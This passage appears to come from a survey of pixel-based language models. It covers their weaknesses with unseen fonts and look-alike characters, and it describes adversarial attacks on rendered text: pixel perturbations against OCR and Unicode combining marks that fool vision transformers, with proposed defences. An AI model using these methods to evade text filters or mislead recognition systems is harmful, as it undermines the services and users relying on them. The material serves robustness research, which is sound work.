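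PIXEL also had trouble with fonts not seen in training, so a change that readers barely notice can still affect it. A word's position also matters, because the borders between squares may cut the same letters in different places. *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models* (2023) found that a more structured layout reduces the number of distinct squares a model encounters. According to *Evaluating Pixel Language Models on Non-Standardized Languages* (2024), PIXEL also needs more fine-tuning steps than a comparable token-based model, and the images take up much more disk space than plain text.

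*Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) draws each word separately, which saves time because a program can draw the whole vocabulary in advance and store one row of pixels per word. Rendering a text then means multiplying its one-hot vectors by this table, as with an embedding matrix, but words that look alike have similar rows before any training. The method shrinks long words to fit a fixed width, so inserting a letter may alter the pixels of the whole word.

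Recent pixel models also generate text. *MIXAR* (2026) tested such models, with up to 477 million parameters, by giving each letter a 10% chance of being replaced with a look-alike. On two English tests, the pixel models kept 54% to 83% of their original accuracy, compared with 26% to 56% for models with tokenisers. The pixel models still lost a good deal of accuracy, even though the replacements hardly change the image of the text.

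### Attacks on rendered text

Rendering text as an image gives an attacker many values to change slightly, which image attacks need and text itself lacks. *MIXAR* notes that vision models' sensitivity to adversarial attacks is also a concern for pixel-based language models.

The danger had already appeared in optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into strings. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) showed that minor changes to an image could mislead Tesseract, a popular OCR program, and tested the attack on language applications that use OCR output. Modern OCR doesn't classify letters one at a time, so pasting separately altered letters into the image didn't work, and the attacker has to optimise the image as a whole. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) considers an attacker with less access, who can submit images but sees only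 the text the system returns. The attack can change each pixel by at most ε, the usual limit for images.

These attackers supply the image themselves. If a service accepts only strings and draws the image itself, the attacker can't set pixels directly, but can still choose characters for the pixels they produce. *When Vision Fails* (2023) does this with combining marks, the Unicode characters that add accents, dots and strokes to a letter. The attacker is limited to a finite list of marks, but each changes only a few pixels in a particular place, so adding one is almost like changing individual pixels. People can still read the text, but the attack fools both OCR and vision transformers, the type of network that PIXEL uses. The paper also proposes defences against such marks. Deleting them all would stop the attack, but it would also remove accents and vowel signs that many languages need.
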